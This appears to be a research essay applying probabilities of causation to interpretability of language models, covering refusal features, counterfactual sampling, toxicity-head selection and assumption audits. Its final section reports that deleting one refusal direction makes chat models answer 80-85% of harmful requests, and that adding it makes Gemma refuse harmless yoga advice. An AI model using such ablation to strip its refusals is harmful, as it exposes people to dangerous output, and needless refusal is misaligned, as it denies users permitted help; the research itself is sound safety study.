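The lower limit is the average effect, if it is positive. The upper limit holds because every dependent prompt is among both the 90 that the model refuses with the feature on and the 70 that it answers with the feature off, so there can be at most 70. With coin-toss assignment, dividing both limits by P(y_x) gives the range for PN, and dividing them by P(y′_x′) gives the range for PS.

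Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, proved that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning that narrowing them requires further data or assumptions. They treated the group sizes as unknowns, wrote the observed rates as constraints, and calculated the largest and smallest values that the constraints allow.

The lower limit for PN also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the refusal rate with the feature on divided by the rate with it off. Here RR is 3 and the limit is 0.67. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required RR to exceed 2 before holding a defendant responsible for an illness, since PN is then above one half. By the same standard, if switching a feature off cuts refusals by more than half, most of the refusals depended on the feature.

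Further information about the prompts can narrow the range. Suppose 50 of the prompts are harmful and 50 harmless. With the feature on, the model refuses all 50 harmful prompts and 40 of the harmless ones. With it off, the model refuses 28 harmful prompts and 2 harmless ones. The totals are still 90 and 30, but PNS is now between 0.60 and 0.62, because the feature cannot prevent refusal on any of the harmful prompts and can prevent it on at most 2 of the harmless ones. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) generalises this method to several kinds of background information, including incomplete knowledge of the causal structure.

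### How the three differ from the average effect

The average effect is the share of dependent prompts minus the share of prompts on which the feature prevents a refusal. In the table it is 0.60 in both columns, because 60 − 0 and 70 − 10 both equal 60. PNS counts only the dependent prompts, so it is higher than the average effect whenever the feature prevents any refusals.

Average effects can leave PN and PS anywhere between 0 and 1. In one of Pearl's examples, a gambler bets on a fair coin and wins a dollar for a correct guess. He wins half the time whether he bets heads or tails, so the choice has no average effect. But whenever he bets heads and wins, tails would have lost, and whenever he bets tails and loses, heads would have won. PN and PS are therefore both 1, and PNS is 1/2. If a dishonest bookmaker ignored the bets and paid out on half of them at random, the gambler would win equally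 often, but all three probabilities would be 0. Likewise, a feature with no average effect on refusal could be irrelevant, or it could decide the outcome on every prompt.

PN can also be substantial when the average effect is tiny. Pearl compares leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah who had high or low exposure to fallout from nuclear tests. In the high-exposure group, 30 of 69,160 died, compared with 16 of 59,026 in the low-exposure group. High exposure raised the risk by less than 2 in 10,000, and PS is about as small. But if radiation protected no child and exposure was unrelated to other causes, PN is 0.375, so more than a third of the children who died after high exposure would have survived with low exposure. Similarly, a feature could have almost no effect on how often a model deceives and still be necessary for a third of its deceptions.

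PN and PS also respond differently to the rest of the network. Pearl proves that adding an independent inhibitor of the outcome leaves PN unchanged, and that adding an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged. The column in which the feature never prevents a refusal shows how this works:

| Change to the model | Refusals, feature on | Refusals, feature off | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
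| None | 90 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| A later component cancels half of all refusals at random | 45 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Another route refuses half of the remaining prompts at random | 95 | 65 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

A backup route therefore lowers a feature's PN without making the feature less able to cause refusal. A low PN is evidence that the model has other ways to refuse, and a low PS is evidence that the feature cannot cause refusal without something else or that something is blocking its effect.

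### Refusals that the feature prevents

Under *monotonicity*, switching the feature on never turns a refusal into an answer. In the example, this means c = 0, which selects the column with 30, 60, 0 and 10. The ranges shrink to single values, each at the lower limit:

PNS = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, PN = 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, PS = 0.60/0.70 = 0.86.

If monotonicity is false, these values are still correct lower bounds, so assuming monotonicity doesn't exaggerate the feature's importance in this experiment. But the assumption can hide the prompts on which the feature has the opposite effect.

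A feature that causes a behaviour on some prompts can prevent it on others. Suppose the model on a cookery website refuses off-topic requests but gives emergency advice when a feature for danger is active. That feature may cause most of the model's refusals of harmful requests. But when a user writes that a child has swallowed bleach, the model helps if the feature is on and refuses if it is off. Refusals that appear only with the feature off can also be an artefact of the edit, for instance if the damaged model declines because it no longer understands the question. In the case of deception, deleting the feature could make the model lie on prompts where it would otherwise be honest, and anyone planning to delete the feature would want to know about those prompts.

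Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions violates monotonicity slightly, because the deletion stopped 32 of the 44 questions but also produced 2 new ones. The totals show only the net loss of 30. If we treat the intact run as having the feature on, assuming monotonicity therefore gives a PN of 68 per cent instead of the correct 73. The error is small, and without the assumption the totals would only place the PN between 68 and 100 per cent.

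Monotonicity has one testable consequence, which is that the refusal rate in unedited runs must be no lower than the rate with the feature always off and no higher than the rate with it always on. This test is weak. With coin-toss assignment, the column with 10 prevented refusals violates monotonicity but still passes, because the refusal rate is 30 per cent with the feature off, 60 per cent in unedited runs and 90 per cent with the feature on. A weaker assumption is that the feature raises the probability of refusal on every prompt when the model picks its tokens at random. Pearl cites a proof by James Robins and Sander Greenland that this assumption leaves the bounds as wide as before.

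Jun and Lee (2026) point out in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* that monotonicity can depend heavily on how researchers define the cause and the outcome. For example, a feature might change blunt refusals into evasive replies that contain no stock refusal phrase. String matching would record a refusal only when the feature is off, although the model withholds the answer in both cases.

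Single values also follow from the assumption, made by Galhotra and Halpern (2024) in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, that the outcomes under different settings of the cause are independent of each other. In the example, the share of dependent prompts would then be 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, with a PN of 0.70 and a PS of 0.90. They say that the assumption can fail if something unobserved affects the outcome under both settings. The content of the prompt does this, since a model that refuses a very harmful request with the feature on will often refuse it with the feature off. The assumption is more plausible among prompts that are alike in every relevant respect, but it is hard to know when they are.

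### Harmful prompts that activate the feature

The coin toss made the feature *exogenous*, meaning that nothing influenced both its value and the refusal. More exactly, P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_x′) = P(y | x′). The refusal rate among prompts where the feature happens to be on therefore equals the rate a researcher would get by turning it on for every prompt, and the same holds when the feature is off.

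Ordinary prompts are different. Harmful content activates the feature, and it may also lead to refusal by other routes. Take the column where the feature never prevents a refusal, and suppose the feature is naturally on for 50 of the prompts, most of them harmful:

| The model refuses | Feature naturally on | Feature naturally off |
|---|---|---|
| either way | 24 | 6 |
| only with the feature on | 24 | 36 |
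| never | 2 | 8 |
| **Refusals in the unedited run** | 48 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Setting the feature on or off everywhere still gives 90 and 30 refusals, respectively. But someone who only observes the unedited model sees refusal rates of 96 per cent with the feature on and 12 per cent with it off. If they treated the feature as exogenous, they would calculate a PN of (0.96 − 0.12)/0.96 = 0.875. The correct value is 24/48 = 0.50, because half of the refusals with the feature on would also have happened with it off.

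Pearl's formula for PN under monotonicity corrects for this:

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y) = (0.54 − 0.30)/0.48 = 0.50.

The unedited model refuses 54 prompts, and switching the feature off everywhere leaves 30. The switch changes nothing where the feature was already off, so all 24 of the lost refusals come from the 48 prompts that combined an active feature with a refusal. Monotonicity ensures that no new refusals hide part of the loss. The matching formula for sufficiency is

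PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′) = (0.90 − 0.54)/0.44 = 0.82.

PNS is still 0.60, the sum of its two parts: 0.48 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.82 = 0.60. The value of 0.67 from the coin-toss experiment is correct for randomly assigned features, but refusals in ordinary use come disproportionately from harmful prompts, which have more routes to refusal.

Combining the edited and unedited runs restricts PN even without monotonicity. With the feature off everywhere, the model answers 70 prompts. On 44 of these, the feature was already off and the model already answered, so at most 26 refusals can have depended on the feature. PN is therefore at most 26/48, and the bounds that Tian and Pearl derive for combined data put it between 0.50 and 0.54. Without assuming exogeneity, neither kind of data alone would restrict PN.

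Pearl's firing squad is an extreme case. A court orders an execution half the time, and when it does, a captain signals two accurate riflemen to shoot. The prisoner dies whenever the first rifleman fires and survives whenever he doesn't, so a naive calculation gives a PN of 1. But the second rifleman fires whenever the first does, so the prisoner would have died anyway and the true PN is 0. The first rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner on its own, so PS is 1. Two features that respond to the same harmful prompt and can each trigger a refusal would produce the same numbers.

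The error can also go the other way. In Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit over a drug, 16 of 1,000 patients die when doctors assign it and 14 of 1,000 when they withhold it, which suggests that the drug caused only an eighth of the deaths among its users. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die, because terminally ill patients avoid the drug. Under monotonicity, the combined formula gives (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1, so the drug caused every death among those who chose it.

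Researchers who have recorded activations and replies but run no interventions can still use the naive calculation as an upper bound if they accept two assumptions. The first is monotonicity. The second is that if the feature were set the same way for every prompt, whether on or off, the prompts where it is naturally on would be at least as likely to lead to refusal as the others. Jun and Lee prove that PN, PS and PNS then cannot exceed their naive values, although all three could be as low as zero. Both assumptions hold in the example, where the upper bound for PN is 0.875. The method is therefore a reasonable way to show that a feature matters little, but it cannot show that a feature matters.

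### Graded refusals and features

Refusal can be partial, so a judge may score each reply from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (outright refusal). *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends PN to such scores by using two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, PN is the fraction of replies scoring at least 0.7 with the feature on that would have scored below 0.3 with it off. This ignores small changes in tone. PS can be extended in the same way.

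Suppose the researcher assigns the feature's state at random. With the feature on, 80 of 100 replies score at least 0.7. With it off, 20 score at least 0.7, 12 score between 0.3 and 0.7, and 68 score below 0.3. At most 32 of the 80 strong refusals would have scored 0.3 or above with the feature off, so at least 48 would have scored below 0.3, and PN is at least 48/80 = 0.60. It is at most 68/80 = 0.85. If the feature never lowers a score (monotonicity), the 20 replies that are strong refusals without it are also strong refusals with it, which reduces the maximum to 60/80 = 0.75. Monotonicity therefore no longer gives a single value unless the two thresholds are the same, which in effect makes the score a yes-or-no measure again.

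Chaoge and colleagues suggest assuming instead that prompts with high scores under one setting tend to have high scores under the other. They tried this on 4,642 births, asking how often a baby of at least 3,000 grams born to a non-smoker would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if the mother had smoked. Without either assumption, the estimate was between 6.3 and 14.3 per cent. Monotonicity lowered the maximum to 8.8 per cent, and the alternative to 9.7 per cent. The alternative also requires choosing a mathematical form for the relationship between the two scores, but for refusal it seems easier to defend than the claim that a feature never works in reverse.

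A feature can have more than two settings. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives bounds for causes and outcomes that can take more than two values, so a researcher could compare low, typical and high activation without merging two of them.

### How many prompts the estimates need

All these bounds use refusal rates estimated from samples. If the rates of 90 and 30 per cent came from separate random samples of 100 prompts each, the 95 per cent margin of error on their difference would be about 11 percentage points. That is more than the width of the range from 0.60 to 0.70, so sampling error would matter more than the choice between the two columns.

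Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate a worst-case margin for the upper limit on PNS when a study combines m runs in which researchers set the cause with n unedited runs:

margin = 1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

With 100 samples of each kind, the margin is 0.22. A margin of 0.05 requires 1,921 of each, compared with 6,147 under the method in Li, Mao and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2022). Cheng and colleagues suggest that about 500 can be enough in practice, because the average error in their simulations was small at that size. But they averaged signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel, and individual estimates still varied considerably at 481. Using 1,921 is safer for a single study. Splitting the prompts into categories to narrow the bounds increases the total required, because each category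 needs its own sample. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, used only subgroups with at least 1,300 samples of each kind.

Estimating PN takes far more data when the behaviour is rare, because the corrected formula divides by P(x, y), the share of prompts on which the feature is on and the behaviour occurs. If the feature is on and the model deceives on 1 per cent of prompts, an error of half a percentage point in P(y) − P(y_x′) changes the estimate of PN by 0.5.

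## The assumptions behind a causal claim about a feature

A doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so medical researchers have to infer Pearl's probabilities by comparing groups. A researcher studying a language model can run the same prompt twice, change only the feature, and compare the replies. This makes some of the usual assumptions unnecessary and lets the researcher check others.

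### Running the same prompt twice

The simplest case is deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Each prompt then has exactly one reply with the feature on and one with it off. A researcher who records both can count how many prompts the model refuses in both conditions, only with the feature on, only with it off, or in neither. The share refused only with the feature on is the exact PNS for the prompts tested, whereas refusal rates of 90 and 30 per cent only narrowed PNS to between 0.60 and 0.70. Calculating PN and PS also requires an unedited run to show whether the feature was originally on.

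The researcher no longer has to assume that the feature is exogenous, because they set it themselves and use the same prompt in both runs. They can now also check monotonicity, since any prompt that the model refuses only with the feature off is a counterexample. Even if a random sample of 300 prompts contains no counterexamples, about 1 per cent of the prompts it was drawn from could still be counterexamples.

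Decoding is often not deterministic even when the sampling temperature is set to zero. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation: a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. A different batch size can change how the server rounds its sums, and a tiny change is enough to alter which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

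Software can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system whose results do not depend on batch size, but which runs about 34 per cent slower on average. Mahale also recommends rerunning the unedited system to see how much its behaviour varies, and reporting no effect smaller than that variation.

### Sharing the randomness

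Chat models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A prompt therefore has a probability of refusal, and two unedited runs may differ. To test whether a particular refusal depended on the feature, the researcher has to edit the feature and repeat the run with the same random choices.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick:

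1. For every position in the reply and every token w in the vocabulary, draw a separate random number u(w) from the Gumbel distribution. One way is to draw r evenly between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log r).
2. Add u(w) to the token's logit ℓ(w), and pick the token with the highest total.
3. Edit the feature and run the model again with the same values of u(w).

Step 2 picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Since u contains all the randomness, fixing u gives each prompt one reply with the feature and one without.

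Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "Sorry" and 1.0 for "Sure", and the noise values are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model starts with "Sorry". If deleting the feature lowers the first logit to 1.2, the totals become 1.5 and 1.9, and the model starts with "Sure". With noise values of 1.5 and 0.1, the model would have started with "Sorry" with or without the feature.

The two runs have to use the same noise at the same position. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that reusing a random seed does not ensure this when the two inputs differ in length, so they store the random number generator's state for each token. If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues draw values that would have produced the observed reply. They draw the winning token's total of logit plus noise, then draw lower totals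 for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same reply, so this method yields a range of possible counterfactual replies. Researchers could apply it to a deceptive reply found in a log.

### Why PN can depend on the sampler

A *coupling* is a rule for pairing the random choices in one run with those in another. Suppose that on one prompt the model's first token is "Sorry" 90 per cent of the time with the feature on and 30 per cent with it off, and is otherwise "Sure". Suppose also that this token determines whether the model refuses.

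| Coupling | Refuses either way | Only with feature on | Only with feature off | Never | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise in both runs | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Independent random numbers | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| A random number r in one run, 1 − r in the other | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.78 |

The refusal rates are 90 and 30 per cent in every row, so no number of separate runs could show which row is correct. PN therefore depends on the network and on an assumption about the sampler.

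The main argument for Gumbel noise is that it guarantees *counterfactual stability*. If an edit multiplies the original token's probability by at least as much as another token's, the second run cannot switch to that other token. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model samples A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If an edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the second run still picks A.

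A common alternative lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose "Sure", "Sorry" and "That" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, in that order. If the random number is 0.55, the method picks "Sorry". After an edit changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the same number gives "That", although the edit raised the probability of "Sorry" by a larger factor. If "Sorry" came first, this edit could never replace it. The order of the vocabulary is arbitrary, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether a feature was necessary.

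Ravfogel and colleagues also consider samplers that add independent noise from a single distribution to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. Among these, only samplers with Gumbel noise reproduce the model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But they acknowledge that other kinds of sampler can be stable too, and defend their choice partly by its long use in research on human decisions. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) treats Gumbel sampling as one of several couplings. Another is *maximal coupling*, which makes the two runs pick the same token as often as their probabilities allow.

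Mahale compared couplings on artificial distributions over 32 tokens. For one pair of distributions, the two runs produced the same token 82 per cent of the time with maximal coupling, 41 per cent when they shared a random number and listed the tokens in a fixed order, and 9 per cent when each run sorted its tokens by probability. Only the first figure is determined by the distance between the distributions. The others changed greatly with the vocabulary size and the way Mahale generated the distributions.

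The choice of coupling matters much less when the feature nearly determines the outcome. If the refusal rate on a prompt is 99 per cent with the feature on and 2 per cent with it off, PN is between 0.98 and 0.99 under any coupling. A researcher can therefore sample each prompt many times, calculate the bounds for each one, and rely on a particular coupling only if the combined range is too wide.

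Even a good coupling does not keep two long replies comparable. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL's weights to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and generated the edited model's versions with matching noise. About 55 per cent of these mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Many also changed in unrelated ways, because one different token alters the context for all later ones. Stability applies to single tokens, so a feature can still prevent a refusal over a whole reply without violating stability.

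A feature may have a causal role even if changing it leaves the outcome the same. Mahale constructs a chain in which an early step affects the outcome both directly and through a later step. The later step copies the early one nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. The two routes have equal weight, so their effects cancel exactly whenever noise makes the later step do the opposite. Changing the early step then leaves the outcome the same, although both routes affect it.

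### What rerunning leaves open

A prompt-by-prompt count shows what happened when a researcher made a certain edit. Whether the edit changed the right variable is a separate matter. Suppose later layers decide whether to refuse by reading a direction r, and the researcher deletes a direction s whose cosine similarity with r is 0.6. The activation h = 10r has the value 10 on r and 6 on s. Deleting s gives

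h' = 10r − 6s, and h'·r = 10 − 6×0.6 = 6.4.

If the model refuses only when the value on direction r exceeds 7, deleting direction s stops the refusal, even though s is not the direction the model uses to trigger refusal.

The count also depends on what "absent" means, since setting a feature to its average, to zero or to its value on a matched prompt can produce different replies. Mahale reports a companion study in which analyses varied in seven choices, including the ablation method, and 73.2 per cent of pairs of analyses disagreed about the same claim. Even with a sensible replacement, the deletion may be incomplete, which the refit test checks for. An installed value may also act through a dormant pathway.

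PN also depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose it is 0.95 for plainly worded requests and 0.40 for requests disguised as role-play. The overall PN is then 0.90 if a tenth of the relevant refusals come from role-play, and 0.68 if half do. Neither figure covers types of disguise missing from the test prompts.

Errors in judging the replies can also look like effects of the feature. Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts both with and without the edit, and the judge misses one refusal in ten, independently each time. On average, the feature will appear necessary for refusal on 9 prompts, and another 9 will appear to violate monotonicity, although the edit had no effect on refusal. Having a person read the replies that appear to violate monotonicity is a quick way to catch such errors.

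### Estimating PNS from unedited runs

Testing candidate features by intervention requires at least one extra run per prompt for each feature. Estimating the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from unedited runs takes less compute but requires much stronger assumptions.

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, proposed the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) as a standard for judging what a network should represent. In their example, the task is to label pictures that contain a dog. A dog's face is sufficient for the label. Grass often appears in the same pictures but does not determine the label, so they call it *spurious*. A representation of both the face and the four legs is *inefficient*, because the legs are not necessary once the face is there. PNS tests for both spuriousness and inefficiency. Wang and Jordan warn that data alone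 cannot determine every causal quantity, so they work with observable consequences of causal assumptions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, use a lower bound on PNS from that work to find attention heads responsible for toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and about 1,000 heads each. For each model they:

1. recorded every head's output on texts labelled toxic or non-toxic;
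2. trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input, to summarise the outputs of all the heads on each text in 32 numbers;
3. fitted a linear model that predicts the label from one head's output and this summary;
4. scored every head and selected those with the highest scores.

The summary stands in for confounders, which are properties of the text, such as topic and style, that might influence both the head and the label. Anything that influences many heads at once makes their outputs vary together, so a compressed description of those outputs should capture it. With z for the head's output, c for the summary and Y for the label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), the linear model is

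Y = β₀ + β·z + γ·c + noise,

where the noise has a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with variance σ². For text i, let a_i = β·(z_i − z̄) be the head's contribution to the prediction, where z̄ is the head's average output. Let b_i = γ·(c_i − c̄) be the summary's contribution. The score is then

(1/2σ²) × the sum over texts of (a_i² + 2a_i b_i).

Since a² + 2ab = (a + b)² − b², a head scores well if the predictions vary more when they use both its output and the summary than when they use the summary alone. The score therefore measures prediction, and can be interpreted as measuring causation only if the assumptions hold.

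The score in *CausalDetox* is also not the logarithm of a probability, which cannot exceed zero. With only two texts, one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 and the other with a = −0.5 and b = −0.2, and σ² = 0.25, the score is (0.45 + 0.45)/0.5 = 1.8. The formula can rank heads, but it doesn't give a head's PNS.

The assumptions are doubtful as well. A linear model with normal noise does not suit a label that is always 0 or 1. It also assumes that a head has the same effect on every text, so it cannot represent a head that promotes toxicity in one context and prevents it in another. The summary comes from the heads' own outputs, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect the method is meant to measure. It also misses any confounder that is not reflected in those outputs. More seriously, the label appears to describe the text the model reads, not the text it writes. Editing a head can't change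 whether its input was toxic, so a high score may mean only that the head detects toxicity.

### Testing the selected heads

Wang and colleagues tested the selected heads by steering them away from toxicity and rating the models' output from 0 to 1 with an automatic toxicity classifier. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, this lowered toxicity by 0.01 to 0.05 more than steering heads chosen by probe accuracy. In a variant that adapted the steering to each input, steering the selected heads reduced toxicity in LLaMA-3-8B by 31 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. The score used to select the heads therefore finds ones that are useful for controlling toxicity.

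As a test of necessity, they deleted the highest-ranked heads in LLaMA-3-8B without any steering. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

| Heads deleted | Toxicity, ranked by PNS score | Toxicity, ranked by probe | Perplexity, ranked by PNS score | Perplexity, ranked by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
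| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 | 16.1 | 30.5 |

Deleting the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores reduced toxicity by 16.4 per cent, with much less damage to fluency than deleting the heads selected using the probe. This result is better evidence than the PNS scores that the heads contribute to toxic output. But about 84 per cent of the measured toxicity remained, so these heads were not necessary for most of it, unless other heads compensated. Only the reduction from deleting 36 heads is larger than the reported margin of ±0.034 on the intact model's toxicity score. A comparison with deleting 36 random heads would have helped.

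In the abstract, Wang and colleagues call the heads "necessary and sufficient for toxicity", but in the technical section they write that they "do not claim full structural-equation causal identification" of the model. They present PNS as a principled way to select components, given their assumption about hidden confounders, and offer the deletions as empirical support. They also acknowledge that the selected heads may not be the true causes if the autoencoder misses a confounder. This more careful account describes their evidence fairly, and the abstract should have matched it.

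### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in their *Position* paper, argue that any interpretability paper making a causal claim should list its *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which its data determine the causal quantity. They give examples for four methods:

| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal pathway. The patch does not activate dormant parallel ones. The measure reflects the behaviour of interest. |
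| Sparse autoencoders | The latents are the model's own features, not an arbitrary alternative. Each stands for one concept and cannot be split further. None is missing. |
| Causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) | The match still holds when someone intervenes. The search found a real match and not a statistical accident. |
| Probing with ablation | A few neurons or a small subspace hold the concept. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. |

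No single claim depends on every assumption in the list. A researcher who reports that deleting a latent stopped refusal on 80 of 100 prompts doesn't have to assume that the latent is one of the model's own features, or that the autoencoder found every other feature. Those assumptions matter if the researcher also claims that the model represents harm with this latent.

Lin and Liu object to "validation metric substitution", their term for presenting a good score as if it established the cause. For example, a circuit can be highly faithful while a parallel circuit does the same job. They ask authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they identified the cause. They also ask authors to list their assumptions in a numbered section, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

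To show that researchers rarely do this, Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None fully tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the claim, though three did so in part. Five used a validation metric in place of an identification argument, and three more partly did. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so they rightly do not treat these results as estimates for the whole field.

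Their larger audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They couldn't see sections in the body of a paper, so they were almost certain to find none. Lin and Liu acknowledge this restriction but still call the absence of such sections a robust finding, which the larger audit can't support.

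Its other results are also uncertain. The coders agreed in 57 per cent of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of papers that substituted a metric was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclear the papers are, but it could equally mean that their categories are unclear.

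A logical argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers omit them. Stating an assumption doesn't establish that it is true, however, and *CausalDetox* names its main assumption without showing that it holds.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in their own *Position* paper, are more concerned with whether the wording of a claim fits the experiment. They use Pearl's three levels of causal questions and apply them to refusal:

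- *Association*: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
- *Intervention*: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- *Counterfactual*: on a particular prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They assigned levels partly by verb. For example, they treated "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something. They recognise this and call the gaps potential, so the count is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false conclusions.

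They classify necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt without the component. They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems to contradict the rerun argument. In a deterministic model, the researcher can delete the component, rerun the same prompt and observe the reply. Pearl's definition of a counterfactual requires the same case, the same background noise and one changed variable, and a rerun provides all three. The network's equations determine how everything else responds.

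The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. Anyone with the model can check whether it would have refused if this projection had been 3.0. To check whether it would have refused if it had not recognised the request as harmful, someone must first establish which changes to the activations amount to not recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives a true counterfactual answer. Determinism or shared noise between runs is enough to answer a question about the edit itself, but to answer one about the concept, the researcher also has to show that the edit changed that concept and little else.

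### How much econometrics does a rerunnable system need?

Lin and Liu take economics as their example because economists routinely state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. One could object that economists need these assumptions because they cannot rerun an economy, whereas an interpretability researcher can rerun a network thousands of times.

| Assumption | Unedited runs only | Same prompt with and without the feature |
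|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause of feature and behaviour | needed | not needed |
| A correct statistical model of the outcome | needed if the estimate uses one | not needed for counting |
| Monotonicity | needed for a single value of PN | replaced by a count |
| A coupling of random choices | needed if the model samples | needed if the model samples, unless bounds suffice |
| The edit changes the intended feature and little else | needed to predict the effect of an edit | needed |
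| The tested prompts represent those in the conclusion | needed | needed |
| The judge measures the behaviour | needed | needed |

The reply is right about the first three rows, which cause much of the difficulty in econometrics. Using methods for hidden confounding in an experiment that has none would add assumptions but no information. When there are too many candidates to test directly, an observational score such as the one in *CausalDetox* can produce a shortlist to test with interventions.

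But rerunning does not help with the last three rows, where the ablation and steering experiments most often went wrong. Joshi and colleagues make a related argument against judging interpretability only by success on practical test tasks, an approach they associate with Neel Nanda and others. Two explanations of a model can predict the same success on a test but different results elsewhere, and probes built on SAE latents have failed when the type of input changed. A safety team may have to rely on a feature against attacks it has not seen, so it needs some reason to expect the result to carry over.

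For a refusal direction, it would be more useful to report the details of the experiment than a numbered section of assumptions copied from economics, which would not supply that reason. The useful details are the layers and tokens edited, the value that replaced the original, whether a new probe could still detect the property, the decoding rule, the judge's error rate, and separate results for each type of prompt.

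## Refusal: is one direction necessary and sufficient?

Arditi and colleagues claim that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they deleted the chosen direction throughout the network during responses to 100 harmful requests, and added it at one layer during responses to 100 harmless ones. The intact models refused nearly all the harmful requests and rarely refused the harmless ones. Deleting the direction made them give harmful answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

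In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran similar tests on three newer models. They subtracted the difference-in-means vector instead of projecting it out. A separate model judged whether the replies to harmful requests contained harmful content.

| Model | Harmful replies, intact | Harmful replies, vector subtracted | Harmless requests refused, intact | Harmless requests refused, vector added |
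|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 80% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 85% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 83% | 0.5% | 98.5% |

Adding and removing the vector both have large effects. With the vector added, Qwen refused at least 98 per cent of the harmless requests it normally answers, so the probability of sufficiency for this edit is close to 1.

### Choosing a direction for its effects

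Arditi and colleagues picked each model's direction for its effects on refusal. A model with 30 layers and five tokens after the instruction has 150 candidates. They ran the final tests on other prompts, so the results are not just luck with one set of prompts. But because they selected directions for the same kind of effects they later tested, the experiments show only that each model has some direction that passes both tests. This is a weaker result than identifying the refusal direction on other grounds and then finding that it passes.

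Results from Joad and colleagues suggest that the choice of direction matters a great deal. They deleted many difference-in-means directions, one at a time, and counted how many refusals stopped. Deleting a direction computed from one sample of a safety dataset stopped 1.8 per cent of refusals in Gemma-2-9B and 12.5 per cent in Qwen-7B. Deleting a direction computed from a different, filtered sample of the same dataset stopped 75.8 per cent in Gemma and 87.1 per cent in Qwen.

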